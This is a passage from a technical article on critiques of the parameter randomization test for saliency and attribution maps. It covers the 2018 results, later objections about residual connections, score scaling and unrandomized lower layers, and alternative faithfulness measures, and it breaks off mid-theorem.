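# Critiques of parameter randomization as a test of explanation quality

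## The parameter randomization test and the claims made for it

The parameter randomization test checks methods that explain the predictions of neural networks. A researcher replaces some or all of a trained network's learned weights with random numbers and compares a method's explanations before and after the change. If the two explanations look alike, they can reveal little about what the network learned, because the randomized network has lost some or all of that learning. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) introduced the test and reported that some widely used methods failed it. Researchers have since cited the result against those methods, while others dispute how much failing or passing the test can show.

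### Attribution maps

The explanations at issue are attribution maps, often called saliency maps, which are arrays that give each input feature a score for its part in the model's output. For an image classifier, the features are pixels, and researchers usually draw the map as a picture the size of the photograph, with the high-scoring pixels highlighted. Someone who wants to know why a network labelled a photograph "junco" can see whether the high scores fall on the bird or on the branch under it.

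The simplest map is the gradient ∂S/∂x, where S is the network's score for a class and x is the input image. For each pixel, it gives the rate at which the score would change if that pixel changed slightly. Gradient × input multiplies each of these values by the pixel's own value. Integrated gradients uses a baseline image x̄, often an all-black one. It averages the gradient over the images on the straight line from x̄ to x and multiplies the average by x − x̄. Guided backpropagation follows the usual backward pass for computing gradients, but also sets negative gradients to zero at every ReLU (a common unit that lets positive values through and outputs zero otherwise).

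Grad-CAM is coarser. It weights each feature map of the last convolutional layer by the average gradient of the class score with respect to that map, adds up the weighted maps and keeps the positive part. Guided Grad-CAM multiplies the result by the guided backpropagation map to recover pixel-level detail. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) is a family of methods that pass the output score itself back through the layers, dividing it among each neuron's inputs by a chosen rule.

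Nobody knows independently which pixels a large network relied on, so these methods' maps can't be checked against a known correct answer. *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (Chaszczewicz, 2023) points out that the developers of the early methods judged their maps by eye. This is risky because a map can look convincing and still be wrong about the model. Users need faithfulness, which is how accurately an explanation reflects what the model computes. High scores that fall neatly on the bird may come from a faithful method applied to a sensible network, or from a method that highlights birds whatever the network does. Looking more closely at the map won't show which is the case.

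### How the test works

Because there are no known correct maps to compare against, the test changes the model in a known way. The researcher starts with a trained classifier and a set of test images, and computes the map for each image. The researcher then gives the top layer, which produces the class scores, new random weights, leaving the other layers unchanged, and recomputes the maps to measure how similar each one is to its original. This is repeated, randomizing one more layer each time, until no trained weights remain. Adebayo and colleagues call this cascading randomization, though top-down randomization is a plainer name. The result for each explanation method is a curve that shows whether and how similarity falls as the randomization moves towards the input. Bottom-up randomization is the same procedure starting from the input end, and they report it only in the supplement.

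In a separate version, they randomize one layer at a time and keep all the others at their trained values. This shows how much a method's maps depend on each layer alone. They draw the new weights from a truncated normal distribution, and uniform random weights gave the same results.

The comparison needs a similarity score, and the paper uses several. Spearman's rank correlation compares the order in which two maps rank the pixels, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. An earlier short version of the work, *Local Explanation Methods for Deep Neural Networks Lack Sensitivity to Parameter Values* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018), uses ranks because an explanation is useful chiefly for how it orders the parts of the input. The longer paper computes the correlation twice, once on the signed scores and once on their absolute values, which don't show whether a pixel counted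 for or against the class. For the ImageNet photographs, it adds two scores from image processing: SSIM (structural similarity), which compares two pictures patch by patch, and a correlation between histograms of local edge directions.

To find out what a low similarity score means, Adebayo and colleagues also compared real maps for 50 photographs with random noise. All the scores were within 0.005 of zero. So a map that scores near zero after randomization is about as unlike the original as noise is, and in this test that counts in the method's favour. They set no cut-off between a pass and a fail.

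The 2018 paper also includes a companion test, which compares maps from the original trained network with maps from the same network retrained on shuffled labels.

### The 2018 results

In their largest experiment, Adebayo and colleagues randomized Inception v3, a classifier trained on the ImageNet photographs, in 17 stages. They repeated the test on smaller networks, one convolutional and one fully connected, trained on MNIST (handwritten digits) and Fashion MNIST (small pictures of clothes).

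Gradient maps and Grad-CAM maps changed when the weights were randomized, so the paper counts both methods as passing. Guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM failed. The paper reports that, across all architectures and datasets, the two "show no change regardless of model degradation". It also gives a medical example, an Inception v4 network trained to estimate children's ages from bone X-rays. The guided backpropagation map for the trained network is virtually indistinguishable from the map for a network with entirely random weights, so a doctor could not tell from the map alone whether a network had been trained.

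Adebayo and colleagues cite a theoretical analysis that supports the visual results for guided backpropagation. In it, Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018) found that under certain conditions the method partly reconstructs the input image, even with random Gaussian weights. The failure of Guided Grad-CAM is harder to understand. Its map is the product of a guided backpropagation map and a Grad-CAM map, and the Grad-CAM map does change under randomization, so the product should change somewhere. In the published NIPS reviews of *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), a referee noticed that the Guided Grad-CAM images in the submitted version looked identical, pixel for pixel, to the guided backpropagation images beside them, even in a corner where Grad-CAM had assigned zero. The published paper still reported that Guided Grad-CAM fails the test.

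Integrated gradients and gradient × input fall between the two groups. Their maps look almost unchanged, and the outline of the junco is still visible after many blocks of Inception v3 have random weights. Rank correlation on absolute values, SSIM and the edge histograms also show little change. But rank correlation on the signed scores drops to zero almost as soon as the top layers are randomized.

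This happens because these methods multiply the gradient by the input. Randomizing the weights scrambles the gradient, including its sign, but leaves the input image unchanged. A black pixel has the value zero, so it scores zero under any gradient, while a bright pixel tends to get a large score of arbitrary sign. A plot of absolute values therefore still shows the picture. Adebayo and colleagues illustrate this without a network by multiplying an image by each of two random vectors, and the structure of the image dominates both products. Their illustration uses MNIST digits, which are mostly black, and another referee in the NIPS reviews doubted that the effect would be as strong in ordinary photographs. That referee thought the real fault of these methods is that they treat the value zero as special, which makes sense for a digit on a black background but much less for a photograph of a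 bird.

The scores also conflict for Grad-CAM, which passed the test. By the paper's own account, Grad-CAM's SSIM curve on Inception v3 is at the top, together with those of guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM. High SSIM means little change, so by that score alone Grad-CAM would have looked as bad as the two rejected methods.

The test also depends on judgement in another way. The earlier short version concluded, more harshly, that networks with random weights yield maps "both visually and quantitatively similar" to those of trained networks. It reported that the rank correlation for the plain gradient fell at first, then held remarkably steady as the weights in the network's middle blocks were randomized. The longer version, later the same year, counted the gradient as one of the two methods that clearly passed.

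### The argument from edge detectors

A comparison with edge detection makes failing the test look damning. An edge detector marks sharp transitions in an image. It has no training data and no connection to any classifier, so it cannot explain why a classifier labeled a bird "junco". Yet Adebayo and colleagues compared its output with attribution maps for the same photographs and found some of them strikingly similar, especially those from guided backpropagation and its variants. An edge detector even highlights the parts of the bird that seem relevant to the label, and a person who expects an explanation is apt to see one. If an image made without a model can pass for an explanation, a map's appearance is poor evidence that it explains the model, and some other check has to establish that the map depends on the model. Replacing the model's weights with random ones is about the most direct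 way to check.

The paper also offers an explanation for the edges. In a linear model, where the output is a weighted sum of the inputs, the gradient is the list of weights, so random weights give a map of white noise and the method passes the test. In a convolutional network with one 3×3 filter w, a ReLU, and a final step that adds up all the responses, the gradient at a pixel is instead a sum over the nine filter positions that cover it. Each position contributes one entry of w if the filter's response there is positive and nothing if it is negative. In a uniform patch of sky, all nine responses have the same sign, so every pixel in the patch gets the same gradient. At the border between sky and bird, the signs vary, and so does the gradient. The border therefore shows up in the map whether w is random or learned.

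The paper only suggests that something similar may happen in deep networks. The earlier version made a related conjecture, that the maps mostly reflect the lower layers, where the architecture alone imposes a good deal of structure even when the weights are random. A referee in the NIPS reviews interpreted the one-filter example differently, arguing that such a network really is an edge detector with some pooling on top, so edges in its map might be the correct explanation of what it does. The example shows how an untrained network can produce a tidy map, but it doesn't establish whether that map is wrong.

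### Four claims

People who rely on the test make at least four different claims on the strength of it, often without separating them:

- (a) A method whose maps never depend on the model explains nothing about the model.
- (b) A good method must show a large change in its maps when the weights become random.
- (c) A method that passes the test is a good method.
- (d) The similarity score ranks methods, so that a lower score means a better method.

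The claims differ greatly in strength. The edge detector is enough to support (a). The other three need further argument, and a critic can reject all of them while accepting (a).

Adebayo and colleagues do assert (a), but they tie it to the user's purpose. They note that every explanation method has some invariances, meaning changes to the model or the data that don't change its output. If one of these conflicts with the user's task, the user can safely reject the method. Someone who wants to debug a model needs maps that respond to the model's parameters, so methods that fail the test are "incapable" of helping. Adebayo and colleagues concede, however, that a map that ignores the learned weights may still depend on the network's architecture, and could be informative for the rare task where knowing the architecture is enough.

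They also assert something close to (b). If a method depends on the learned parameters, they write, "we should expect its output to differ substantially" between the trained network and the random one. An experiment can show that two maps look alike or that their correlation stays high. Concluding from this that the method does not depend on the model requires assuming that dependence would have produced a large difference. The paper gives reasons to expect some difference, such as the linear model in which the map is the weights, but no argument about how large the difference should be for a deep network with, say, only its top layer randomized. This omission hardly matters for guided backpropagation, whose maps do not visibly change even when every weight is random, but it matters very much for a method whose maps change a little. Most of the later criticism starts from this omission.

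The 2018 paper presents the tests as sanity checks to run before using a method, and it does not claim that passing makes a method good. Its authors close by hoping that it will lead to more rigorous evaluation "rather than a verdict on existing methods". They do, though, advertise the tests as a way to assess the "scope and quality" of explanations, which invites a stronger reading. Their referees read the test as a necessary condition, and one wrote in the NIPS reviews that it "can't identify really good explanations, only bad ones".

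The paper also does not rank methods by score. It plots the scores and classes some of the methods as passing or failing. Its scores could not support a ranking, because integrated gradients does well or badly depending on whether the signs are kept. The idea of competing on a score was present from the start, however. The referee who called the test unable to find good explanations also advised naming it and presenting it as a metric that other papers could "cite and optimize for", then predicted that optimizing for it would not advance the field much.

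### How researchers use the test now

In teaching and general argument, the test mostly appears as a minimum requirement. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) calls it a necessary condition that even the most naive explanation method should satisfy, and describes guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM as essentially edge detectors. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) invokes the test for a very different kind of explanation, English sentences that a language model generates to describe another model's internal activations. It argues that a check on an explanation must be able to refute that explanation, and cites the 2018 paper for claim (a), that methods whose output survives weight randomization fail to explain anything about the model, but leaves out the qualification about tasks.

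The test also appears in the standard catalogues of evaluation metrics. In *Unifying VXAI*, a review in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research*, Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues (2026) sorted the metrics proposed in 362 publications into 41 groups, one of which is the "Model Parameter Randomization Test". They file it under fidelity, their term for how correctly and completely an explanation reflects the model's reasoning, alongside tests that remove the highest-scored features and observe the model's output. They say only that an explanation that stays the same under randomization is "likely generic" and uninformative about the model's decision logic. They also hold that metrics that alter the model are suited to benchmarking a method in general, not to judging a particular explanation in use.

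The software toolkit Quantus, however, as the same review describes it, puts randomization tests in a separate category from faithfulness. The classification matters because methods can score better or worse on a fidelity metric, so a reader who finds the test listed among such metrics may well take a lower similarity score as a sign of a more faithful method.

Papers introducing new methods have drawn that conclusion for some time. *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks* (2019) has the recommendation in its title. It modifies gradient × input and LRP, runs top-down randomization on image classifiers, and counts the larger changes in the modified versions' maps in their favour. The usual LRP map still shows the structure of a bird after several blocks of randomization, while the modified one loses much of it. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applies the same procedure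 to the maps of its own image classifier and concludes that the low correlations between the maps before and after randomization suggest that the highlighted regions "are indeed what the model sees". A changed map shows that the weights had some influence on it, but not that it highlights the right regions, and the 2018 paper did not offer the test as a way to find that out.

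## Change in the explanation and change in the model's output

Adebayo and colleagues do not specify how much a method's maps should change when the weights are randomized. Some critics respond that new weights matter to an explanation only because they change the network's behaviour, which the test does not measure.

### Different weights, same function

An example network has two inputs, two hidden units and one output. The first hidden unit computes ReLU(2x₁ − x₂), the second computes ReLU(x₁ + 3x₂), and the output is the second plus four times the first. At x = (1, 1) the hidden units give 1 and 4, so the output is 8.

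Swapping the two hidden units, with each keeping its own incoming and outgoing weights, changes the six weights, listed in order, from 2, −1, 1, 3, 4, 1 to 1, 3, 2, −1, 1, 4. Every entry is different, but the network still computes 4·ReLU(2x₁ − x₂) + ReLU(x₁ + 3x₂), so its output is the same for every input. The gradient × input map at (1, 1) is (9, −1) both before and after the swap. A method whose map changed here would be wrong, because the network's predictions have not changed.

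Swapping only the two outgoing weights changes two entries instead of six, but the output at (1, 1) rises from 8 to 17 and the map becomes (6, 11). The size of a change to the weights is a poor guide to its effect on the function.

No one runs the randomization test by swapping units, and a random draw would practically never produce a swap. The example supports only the first premise of a longer argument:

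1. A faithful map follows the function that the network computes, not the weights as such.
2. Randomizing weights changes that function by an amount that varies with the layer and with the network's architecture.
3. The similarity score compares two maps and includes no measurement of how far the function changed.

If all three hold, a high similarity score has two possible causes, which the score alone can't distinguish. The method may be insensitive to the model, as the 2018 paper inferred about guided backpropagation. Or the network may still compute nearly what it did before, in which case a good method should return nearly the same map.

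Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, develop this criticism in most detail. They accept that changing the parameters should change the model's predictions, which should in turn change the explanation. Their objection is that the predictions may change a lot or very little.

The third premise is plain from the procedure. The first is easier to dispute, since two networks can compute the same function by different internal steps, and someone who studies the steps will want to know that. But an attribution map has one score per input feature and no room for internal steps, so the function is a fair standard for it. The premise is slightly awkward for some of the people who rely on it. LRP, the method that Binder and colleagues mostly use, can under many of its rules give different maps to two networks that compute the same function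 with different wiring. (Swapping hidden units does not affect it.)

### How much one layer matters

The second premise can be tested by experiment. In *Are All Layers Created Equal?*, Zhang, Bengio and Singer (2019) reset a single layer of a trained network, kept the others at their trained values, and measured the error on test images without retraining. They were studying why large networks generalize, not explanations, so they had no stake in the debate over the randomization test. They either returned the layer to the random values it had before training or gave it fresh random values from the same distribution. The second method is much like the version of the randomization test that treats one layer at a time.

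In a fully connected network with three hidden layers of 256 units, trained on MNIST, replacing any one layer's weights with fresh random values reduced the classifier to guessing. Resetting a layer to its original starting values was that damaging only for the first layer and did little harm in the others. Neither set of values contains anything learned from the data, but the rest of the network had presumably adapted to the starting values during training and could still work with them. Knowing that a layer holds random weights is therefore not enough to tell whether the classifier still works, because two draws from the same distribution can affect it very differently.

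Residual networks (ResNets) are much more tolerant. They consist of blocks with skip connections, each of which adds the block's input to the output of the block's layers. The table gives the error rates that Zhang and colleagues found for three depths of ResNet, both intact and with one block reset to its starting values. CIFAR-10 is a set of small colour photographs in ten classes.

| Data | Network | Error, intact (%) | Average error, one block reset (%) |
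|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-50 | 8.40 | 9.77 ± 1.38 |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-101 | 8.53 | 8.87 ± 0.50 |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-152 | 8.54 | 8.74 ± 0.39 |
| ImageNet | ResNet-50 | 34.74 | 38.54 ± 5.36 |
| ImageNet | ResNet-101 | 32.78 | 33.84 ± 2.10 |
| ImageNet | ResNet-152 | 31.74 | 32.42 ± 1.55 |

In the deepest network, resetting one block to its starting values lowers accuracy by 0.2 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and about 0.7 on ImageNet. The paper reports that residual blocks that tolerate this reset also tolerate fresh random values, and suggests that the signal copied past the block dominates what the block adds.

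The averages leave out one exception, the first block of each stage, where the skip path has to change the size of the signal and so can't be a plain copy. On ImageNet, many more blocks are sensitive to randomization, especially in smaller networks such as ResNet-18. Giving fresh random weights to the final linear layer, which turns features into class scores, breaks the network in all of these experiments.

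Error rates are also a coarse measure of change in a model's output. A network can keep giving the right label while its scores for the other 999 classes shift, or while it uses different pixels to reach that label. Anyone defending a method that returns the same map after randomization needs to look at the outputs themselves.

### The path around the randomized layer

Binder and colleagues randomized several layers of an ImageNet-trained ResNet-34, each separately, and compared the network's outputs before and after. For each of three photographs, they plotted the original 1,000 logits (the raw class scores before conversion to probabilities) against the new ones. The two sets remained clearly correlated, whereas the points would have formed a shapeless cloud if the random weights had destroyed the network's function. They conclude that the model stays largely unchanged, so a faithful explanation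 should also stay similar.

They then computed LRP maps for the true class, with random weights in the second convolution of the network's last block. Where the skip connection rejoins the block, LRP divides the score between the skip path and the block's own layers, so each can have a separate map. Randomization left the skip path's map practically the same. It strongly changed the map for the block's own layers, but the scores in that map were weaker, so the full map, which is the sum of the two, looks almost unchanged. This counts against LRP in the test, although, judging by the logits, the network's behaviour for these images had probably not changed much either.

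A short derivation shows why this should happen in any network of the kind. Write φ(x) for the features that reach the block and h(φ(x); θ) for what the block's own layers compute from them with weights θ. The skip connection adds the two:

z = φ(x) + h(φ(x); θ).

Suppose that, for inputs close to x, the layers above the block act on z roughly as a linear function, w·z + c. Substituting for z and collecting the terms gives

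f(x; θ) ≈ w·h(φ(x); θ) + [w·φ(x) + c] = A(x; θ) + B(x).

Only A contains θ, the weights that the researcher randomizes. Many explanation methods, including gradients, gradient × input and integrated gradients, are additive, meaning that the map for a sum of two functions is the sum of their maps. For such a method, the map of f is the map of A plus the map of B, and randomizing θ doesn't change the map of B. To reach a lower similarity score, the method would have to leave B out of its map or add something that isn't in the function, such as noise, and either change would make the map less faithful.

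The paper acknowledges that the approximation needs checking in each case. In a ResNet-34, a ReLU follows the addition, so random weights in the block can switch some features on or off, which changes w and, with it, B.

Some invented numbers make the size of the effect concrete. Let the skip path contribute 3x₁ + x₂ to the output, and let the trained block contribute 0.5x₁ − 0.5x₂. At x = (1, 1) the two inputs receive (3, 1) from the skip path and (0.5, −0.5) from the block. The gradient × input map is (3.5, 0.5) and the output is 4.0. Random weights turn the block's contribution into (−0.4, 0.3). The map is now (2.6, 1.3) and the output 3.9. The cosine similarity of the two maps, which is 1 when they are proportional and 0 when they are at right angles, is

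(3.5 × 2.6 + 0.5 × 1.3) / (√12.5 × √8.45) ≈ 0.95.

The cosine for the block's contribution alone is −0.99, so the randomization has almost exactly reversed what the block does, but the total barely reflects this. Because x₁ ranks above x₂ both before and after randomization, the rank correlation is 1, the worst result the test can give. Yet both maps are exactly right, since the function is linear and each map lists what each input contributes to it.

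The same numbers also show a weakness in the argument. The output fell by only 2.5%, but the contribution of x₂ more than doubled, from 0.5 to 1.3. In a more extreme case, a network that computes 4x₁ becomes one that computes 4x₂. Its output at (1, 1) is 4 both times, but the correct map changes from (4, 0) to (0, 4), and the cosine between the two maps is 0. An unchanged output therefore doesn't guarantee an unchanged correct map, since the network may have reached the same number from other pixels. A thousand logits are much less likely than one to stay similar by coincidence, and the skip connection gives a reason for the similarity. But the first premise requires evidence about how the outputs respond when the image changes, and a scatter plot of logits for a fixed image doesn't contain any.

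### One layer or all of them

B(x) stays constant only if the rest of the network does. Top-down randomization starts with the layer that produces the class scores, so w becomes random at the first stage and w·φ(x) changes too. Binder and colleagues therefore draw their conclusion about the additive term for the single-layer form of the test. The network architecture also matters. The Inception v3 in the 2018 paper has parallel branches but no skip connections, and the small MNIST networks have no skip connections either, so the ResNet-34 result does little to undermine the verdicts that made the test famous. It is much more relevant to later studies that randomize single layers of residual networks and count a stable map as a failure.

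As more layers are randomized, it becomes less plausible that an explanation stays the same because the model's output does. Zhang and colleagues found that layers that can be reset individually with little damage generally can't be reset together. When they reset nearly all the residual blocks at once in networks trained on CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 still performed fairly well, but the deeper networks did not. They could reset up to about half of the layers with much less damage by choosing every other block, or every other layer in a fully connected network. Top-down randomization instead resets consecutive layers starting from the output, always including the final layer.

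By the last stage every weight is random and the classifier is guessing. Suppose that the example network ends up computing −x₁ + 2x₂. The correct map at (1, 1) is now (−1, 2), and its cosine with the original map is −0.32. A method that still returned something close to (3.5, 0.5) would be misreporting the function. Guided backpropagation is in that position with the children's X-rays. The conflation of the two kinds of change can't explain that result away, because here the model has changed about as much as it can. (The two networks might still ignore some of the same pixels, which is a separate argument, about what lower layers pass on.)

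Between the first stage and the last, a reader of the published curves can't tell how much similarity the network's behaviour would justify. Plotting a second curve below the first to show the change in the outputs would give a rough idea. For networks with skip connections, Binder and colleagues propose a different repair, removing the constant component from the map and testing only the remainder. In the worked example, that means comparing (0.5, −0.5) with (−0.4, 0.3), and gradient × input then passes easily. They concede that such repairs are hard to define formally or need tailoring to each architecture. The original test is much more convenient because it runs unaltered on any network with weights.

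### Changes that the scaling hides

The concern so far has been a model that hardly changes. In *A Note About*, Sundararajan and Taly (2018) raised the opposite case, where the model changes a great deal and the explanation changes with it, but the comparison discards the change in the explanation. Sundararajan and Taly, two of the three researchers who introduced integrated gradients, were replying to the earlier short version of the 2018 work.

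Their reply relies on the fact that the integrated gradients scores for an image always add up to the network's output for that image minus its output for the baseline. When random weights replace the learned ones, the logit for the original label drops, so the sum of the scores has to drop as well. They checked this on handwritten digits with a small convolutional network and found that the sum approached zero as the randomization moved down through the layers. The drop wasn't visible in the pictures because software stretches a map's scores for display so that the lowest becomes 0 and the highest 255, which makes a map with tiny scores look as vivid as one with large scores.

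Numerical comparisons also lose information about the overall size of the scores. Rank correlation ignores size by design. According to Binder and colleagues, the 2018 paper divided each map by its largest absolute score before comparing. They object that the maximum is unstable and prefer to divide by the root mean square of the scores. This makes comparisons steadier, but with either method, shrinking every score in a map to a hundredth of its value leaves the normalized map unchanged.

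Some of the fall in the sum comes from how the researchers chose the random weights. Sundararajan and Taly note that the new weights had a standard deviation of 0.01. For a unit with 1,000 inputs, this produces a typical response about a third as large as the inputs (0.01 × √1,000 ≈ 0.32), and the shrinkage compounds from layer to layer. Larger random weights could keep the logits large without restoring anything the network had learned.

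Integrated gradients can't be defended solely on the grounds that the total of its scores follows the logit, and Sundararajan and Taly don't try to do so. A method that divided the network's output among the pixels in proportion to their brightness would also produce scores that add up to the output and shrink towards zero with it, but the pattern in its maps would always be the photograph. The model would affect the maps only through a single number. The randomization test would rightly reject this method, because its scaled maps would stay the same when the parameters were randomized.

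The rest of their defence concerns how black pixels affect the rank correlation. With a black baseline, these pixels score zero whatever the weights, and they make up nearly 80% of a typical MNIST image. Two maps that share so many zeros will agree closely in rank even if their other scores are unrelated, as long as the comparison uses absolute values, which puts the zeros at the bottom of both rankings. If p is the share of pixels that are zero in both maps and the remaining scores are unrelated, the rank correlation is about 3p / (3p + (1 − p)²). That is 0.86 when half the pixels are zero and 0.98 when 80% are. The short version reported a correlation close to 1 for integrated gradients on these digits, and the black background is enough to produce it.

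Sundararajan and Taly repeated the comparison on the nonzero pixels only, averaging over 50 images. The correlation dropped sharply as soon as the output layer was random, then levelled off at around 0.4. Both maps contain the same image as a factor, so their absolute values can correlate even when the gradients are unrelated. To measure this effect, Sundararajan and Taly multiplied pairs of unrelated random vectors by the same image and correlated the absolute values. The average correlation was 0.424, with a 99% confidence interval from 0.413 to 0.437. The correlation for the randomized network therefore levelled off at roughly the value that completely independent gradients would produce on these images. When the signs were kept, it fell to zero.

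The 0.42 matters more to the overall dispute than the black pixels do. The 2018 paper took its zero point from comparisons with pure noise, which is the wrong reference for a method that multiplies by the input. The multiplication is not necessarily a flaw. In a linear model with a black baseline, a pixel's contribution is exactly its weight times its value, so correct maps of the same photograph for two unrelated linear models will share the photograph as a factor and should be somewhat similar.

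Sundararajan and Taly limit their claims to integrated gradients and MNIST. They say they have not shown that the method is trustworthy, only that the evidence against it does not show that it is untrustworthy. They also concede that people who use these maps on images look at pictures rather than numbers, so information lost in the display does not help them. To address this, they propose drawing positive and negative scores separately. In their pictures of digits drawn this way, the trained network's map highlights whole strokes, while maps from the randomized networks look disjointed, with parts of an "8" flipping from positive to negative. They admit that nobody yet knows how viewers interpret the difference.

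### Measuring both changes

If the fault lies in measuring only one of two changes, the obvious cure is to measure both. The older way of doing this leaves the weights alone and changes the input. *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity for Explanations* (2019) defines the infidelity of a map Φ as the average, over some chosen set of changes I to the input, of

(I·Φ − [f(x) − f(x − I)])².

The first term is the change in output that the map predicts, and the bracket is the actual change. *What Makes a Good Explanation?* (2022) describes a related measure for explanations that are themselves small models. It tests whether the small model's output changes with the large model's when the input changes.

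Infidelity separates the correct explanation from an incorrect one in the worked example. Let the two changes be the removal of x₁ and the removal of x₂. The map (3.5, 0.5) predicts both effects exactly for the trained network, and (2.6, 1.3) does so for the network with the random block, so each has an infidelity of zero. If another method returned the old map, (3.5, 0.5), for the randomized network, its predictions would be off by 0.9 and −0.8, and its infidelity would be 0.725. In the randomization test, the correct method gets a similarity score of 0.95 and the other method would get 1. Lower similarity is better in this test, so it ranks the two methods correctly, but the gap is small and the scores don't show that the correct method's infidelity is zero.

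Another option is to keep changing the model, as the randomization test does, but also to record how its function changes. Hedström, Bommer and colleagues (2025) do this in *Evaluating Interpretable Methods via Geometric Alignment of Functional Distortions*, using a criterion they call Generalised Explanation Faithfulness (GEF). GEF compares the changes, or "distortions", that a disturbance produces in the explanation and in the model, and it counts an explanation as faithful if its distortion corresponds to the model's. *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2024) stays closer to the original test. It offers one version that averages out noise by sampling and another that does away with the similarity score, but both still judge the method by its explanations alone.

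The example shows what this kind of comparison can detect, even in a much cruder form than GEF. The change in the function can be measured by the distance between its coefficients. Randomizing the block moves them from (3.5, 0.5) to (2.6, 1.3), a distance of 1.2, and randomizing everything moves them to (−1, 2), a distance of 4.7 from the original. At x = (1, 1), the gradient × input map moves by the same two amounts. An edge detector's output doesn't move either time. A method that returns fresh noise on every run moves by a large amount both times, whether or not the model has changed much. A researcher can see that only the gradient × input map changes in step with the model, without deciding how much change would count as a pass. The plain randomization test would have scored the noise highest after the first step.

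A real network doesn't have just two coefficients to compare, so it is difficult to measure how much its function has changed. Adding 5 to each of 1,000 logits moves the output vector a distance of about 158 but leaves every predicted probability the same, while a much smaller shift in two logits can change the predicted class. Hedström and colleagues argue that current evaluations commonly overlook this problem, failing to account for the curved, non-linear geometry of models and explanations. GEF addresses it with tools from differential geometry and needs no threshold. The paper also presents GEF as a way to combine existing perturbation-based tests, so that researchers don't need a separate one for each task.

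They apply GEF to text, images and tables of data. Besides attribution maps, the methods they compare include local linear approximations, pictures that show what a unit responds to, explanations written by large language models, and sparse autoencoders, which break a network's internal activity down into simpler features. A single measure for all of these would be convenient, since SSIM compares images and can't be applied to text. The metrics run in Quantus, according to the project's description of its code in the software directory Ecosyste.ms. Sebastian Lapuschkin and Wojciech Samek worked on both this paper and the ResNet-34 study.

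Even a perfect measurement of both changes would not show whether an explanation highlights the pixels the output depends on. The method that spreads the output over the pixels by brightness has scores that grow and shrink exactly in proportion to the logit, so a comparison of only the size of the two changes could find it well aligned, even though it just highlights bright pixels. To detect this problem, a researcher has to change the input and check whether the output depends on the pixels with high scores. There is no agreed way to do this either. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) sets out a common notation for a broad class of faithfulness measures so that researchers can see where they differ and what might justify choosing one of them. It covers only tests that hold the model fixed and vary the input, which excludes the parameter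 randomization test.

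## What unrandomized lower layers leave in a faithful explanation

Top-down randomization begins at the output, so every stage except the last leaves some trained layers at the input end. Those layers still extract the features they learned, and the random layers above them receive only those features as input. Binder and colleagues argue that a faithful explanation map must therefore keep part of its pattern, even in a network without skip connections and even when the class scores change completely.

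### Pixels that never reach the random layers

At any stage of the test, the network is a composition,

f(x) = g(φ(x)),

where φ stands for the intact lower layers and g for the randomized upper ones. Binder and colleagues start from a pixel that φ does not respond to, meaning that changing the pixel leaves all of φ's features as they were. Then g receives the same features as before, so f does not respond to the pixel either, whatever weights g has. A faithful method should give such a pixel a score near zero, and common methods do. Integrated gradients multiplies by a gradient that is zero there, and LRP sends scores mostly along connections with nonzero weights. Shapley values, which credit a feature with its average effect when it joins each possible set of other features, are zero for a feature with no effect. The pixel therefore scores low in both maps, which raises the similarity score.

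Suppose φ has two units, h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) and h₂ = ReLU(2x₁ − x₂). The trained upper layer g computes 2h₁ + h₂, and randomization changes it to −h₁ + 3h₂. At x = (1, 1, 1), the output falls from 5 to 1 and the gradient × input map changes from (4, 1, 0) to (5, −4, 0). Both maps are exactly right. They rank the inputs in the same order by absolute value, so their rank correlation is 1, but it is 0.5 when the signs are kept. The score for x₃ is zero whatever the weights in g, because neither unit in φ uses x₃.

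Adebayo and colleagues had already divided the network this way when they blamed the maps' insensitivity to the model on the lower layers. Binder and colleagues accept much of the same dependence on the lower layers but regard it as correct behaviour. They are right about pixels that φ ignores, but when φ responds to a pixel, a map that depends on φ alone leaves out what the upper layers do with the features, so Adebayo and colleagues' criticism still applies.

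### The experiment on VGG-16

VGG-16 is an image classifier with convolutional layers followed by dense ones and no skip connections. Binder and colleagues took a version trained on ImageNet, kept the layers up to layer 12, and gave the rest random weights, repeating this with five random seeds. For three photographs, they compared the LRP maps for the true class (tench, golf ball or church) before and after randomization. If "layer 12" follows their software library's numbering, which also counts ReLU and pooling steps, the unrandomized part φ ended at the sixth of the 13 convolutional layers, and more than half of the network was random.

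Much of the structure survived randomization. Faces and hats, the outline of the fish, the contours of fingers, the flagstick, the ball and the hole had clear positive or negative scores before and after, while the lake surface, skin and grass stayed faint. To find out where this structure came from, Binder and colleagues left out g and computed an LRP map for the sum of the activations at layer 12. Upper-layer weights cannot affect that map, yet the lake, the grass and other uniform surfaces were already faint in it. They say that similarity scores in such cases stay well above zero, especially when computed on absolute values.

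Every map in this experiment is an LRP map, so the maps alone can't show why the lake is faint. It could be because φ hardly responds to the lake, or because LRP is biased towards edges and texture and, like an edge detector, leaves smooth areas dark. A researcher could test this without any explanation method by altering the lake's pixels and measuring how much the activations at layer 12 change. The logic of g(φ(x)) doesn't depend on the result, but whether it applies to these photographs does.

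*Explainable Multi-Camera 3D Object Detection with Transformer-Based Saliency Maps* (2023) provides some independent support. Its detector uses a ResNet to extract features from the camera images and a transformer to turn them into detected objects. When both parts had random weights, the saliency maps were meaningless. When the ResNet was trained and only the transformer was random, the maps were very noisy, but some areas of relevant objects still stood out. The paper reasonably takes the noise as a sign that the maps are sensitive to the transformer. The remaining highlights are what a trained φ under a random g should produce, although the maps were compared only by eye.

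### Large activations under random weights

Almost all pixels in a photograph cause at least a faint response in φ. A g with a very large weight on a weak feature could turn that response into a high score, but Binder and colleagues' Theorem 2 shows that random weights seldom do this.

The theorem concerns a single neuron in the first randomized layer. Its inputs are activations from φ, none of them negative, and its weights are independent draws from a normal distribution with mean zero. Let L be a set of large activations and S a set of small ones, such that every activation in L is at least K times every activation in S. Suppose that the weighted sum over L comes out positive. Then the probability that the weighted sum over S is at least as large is no more than

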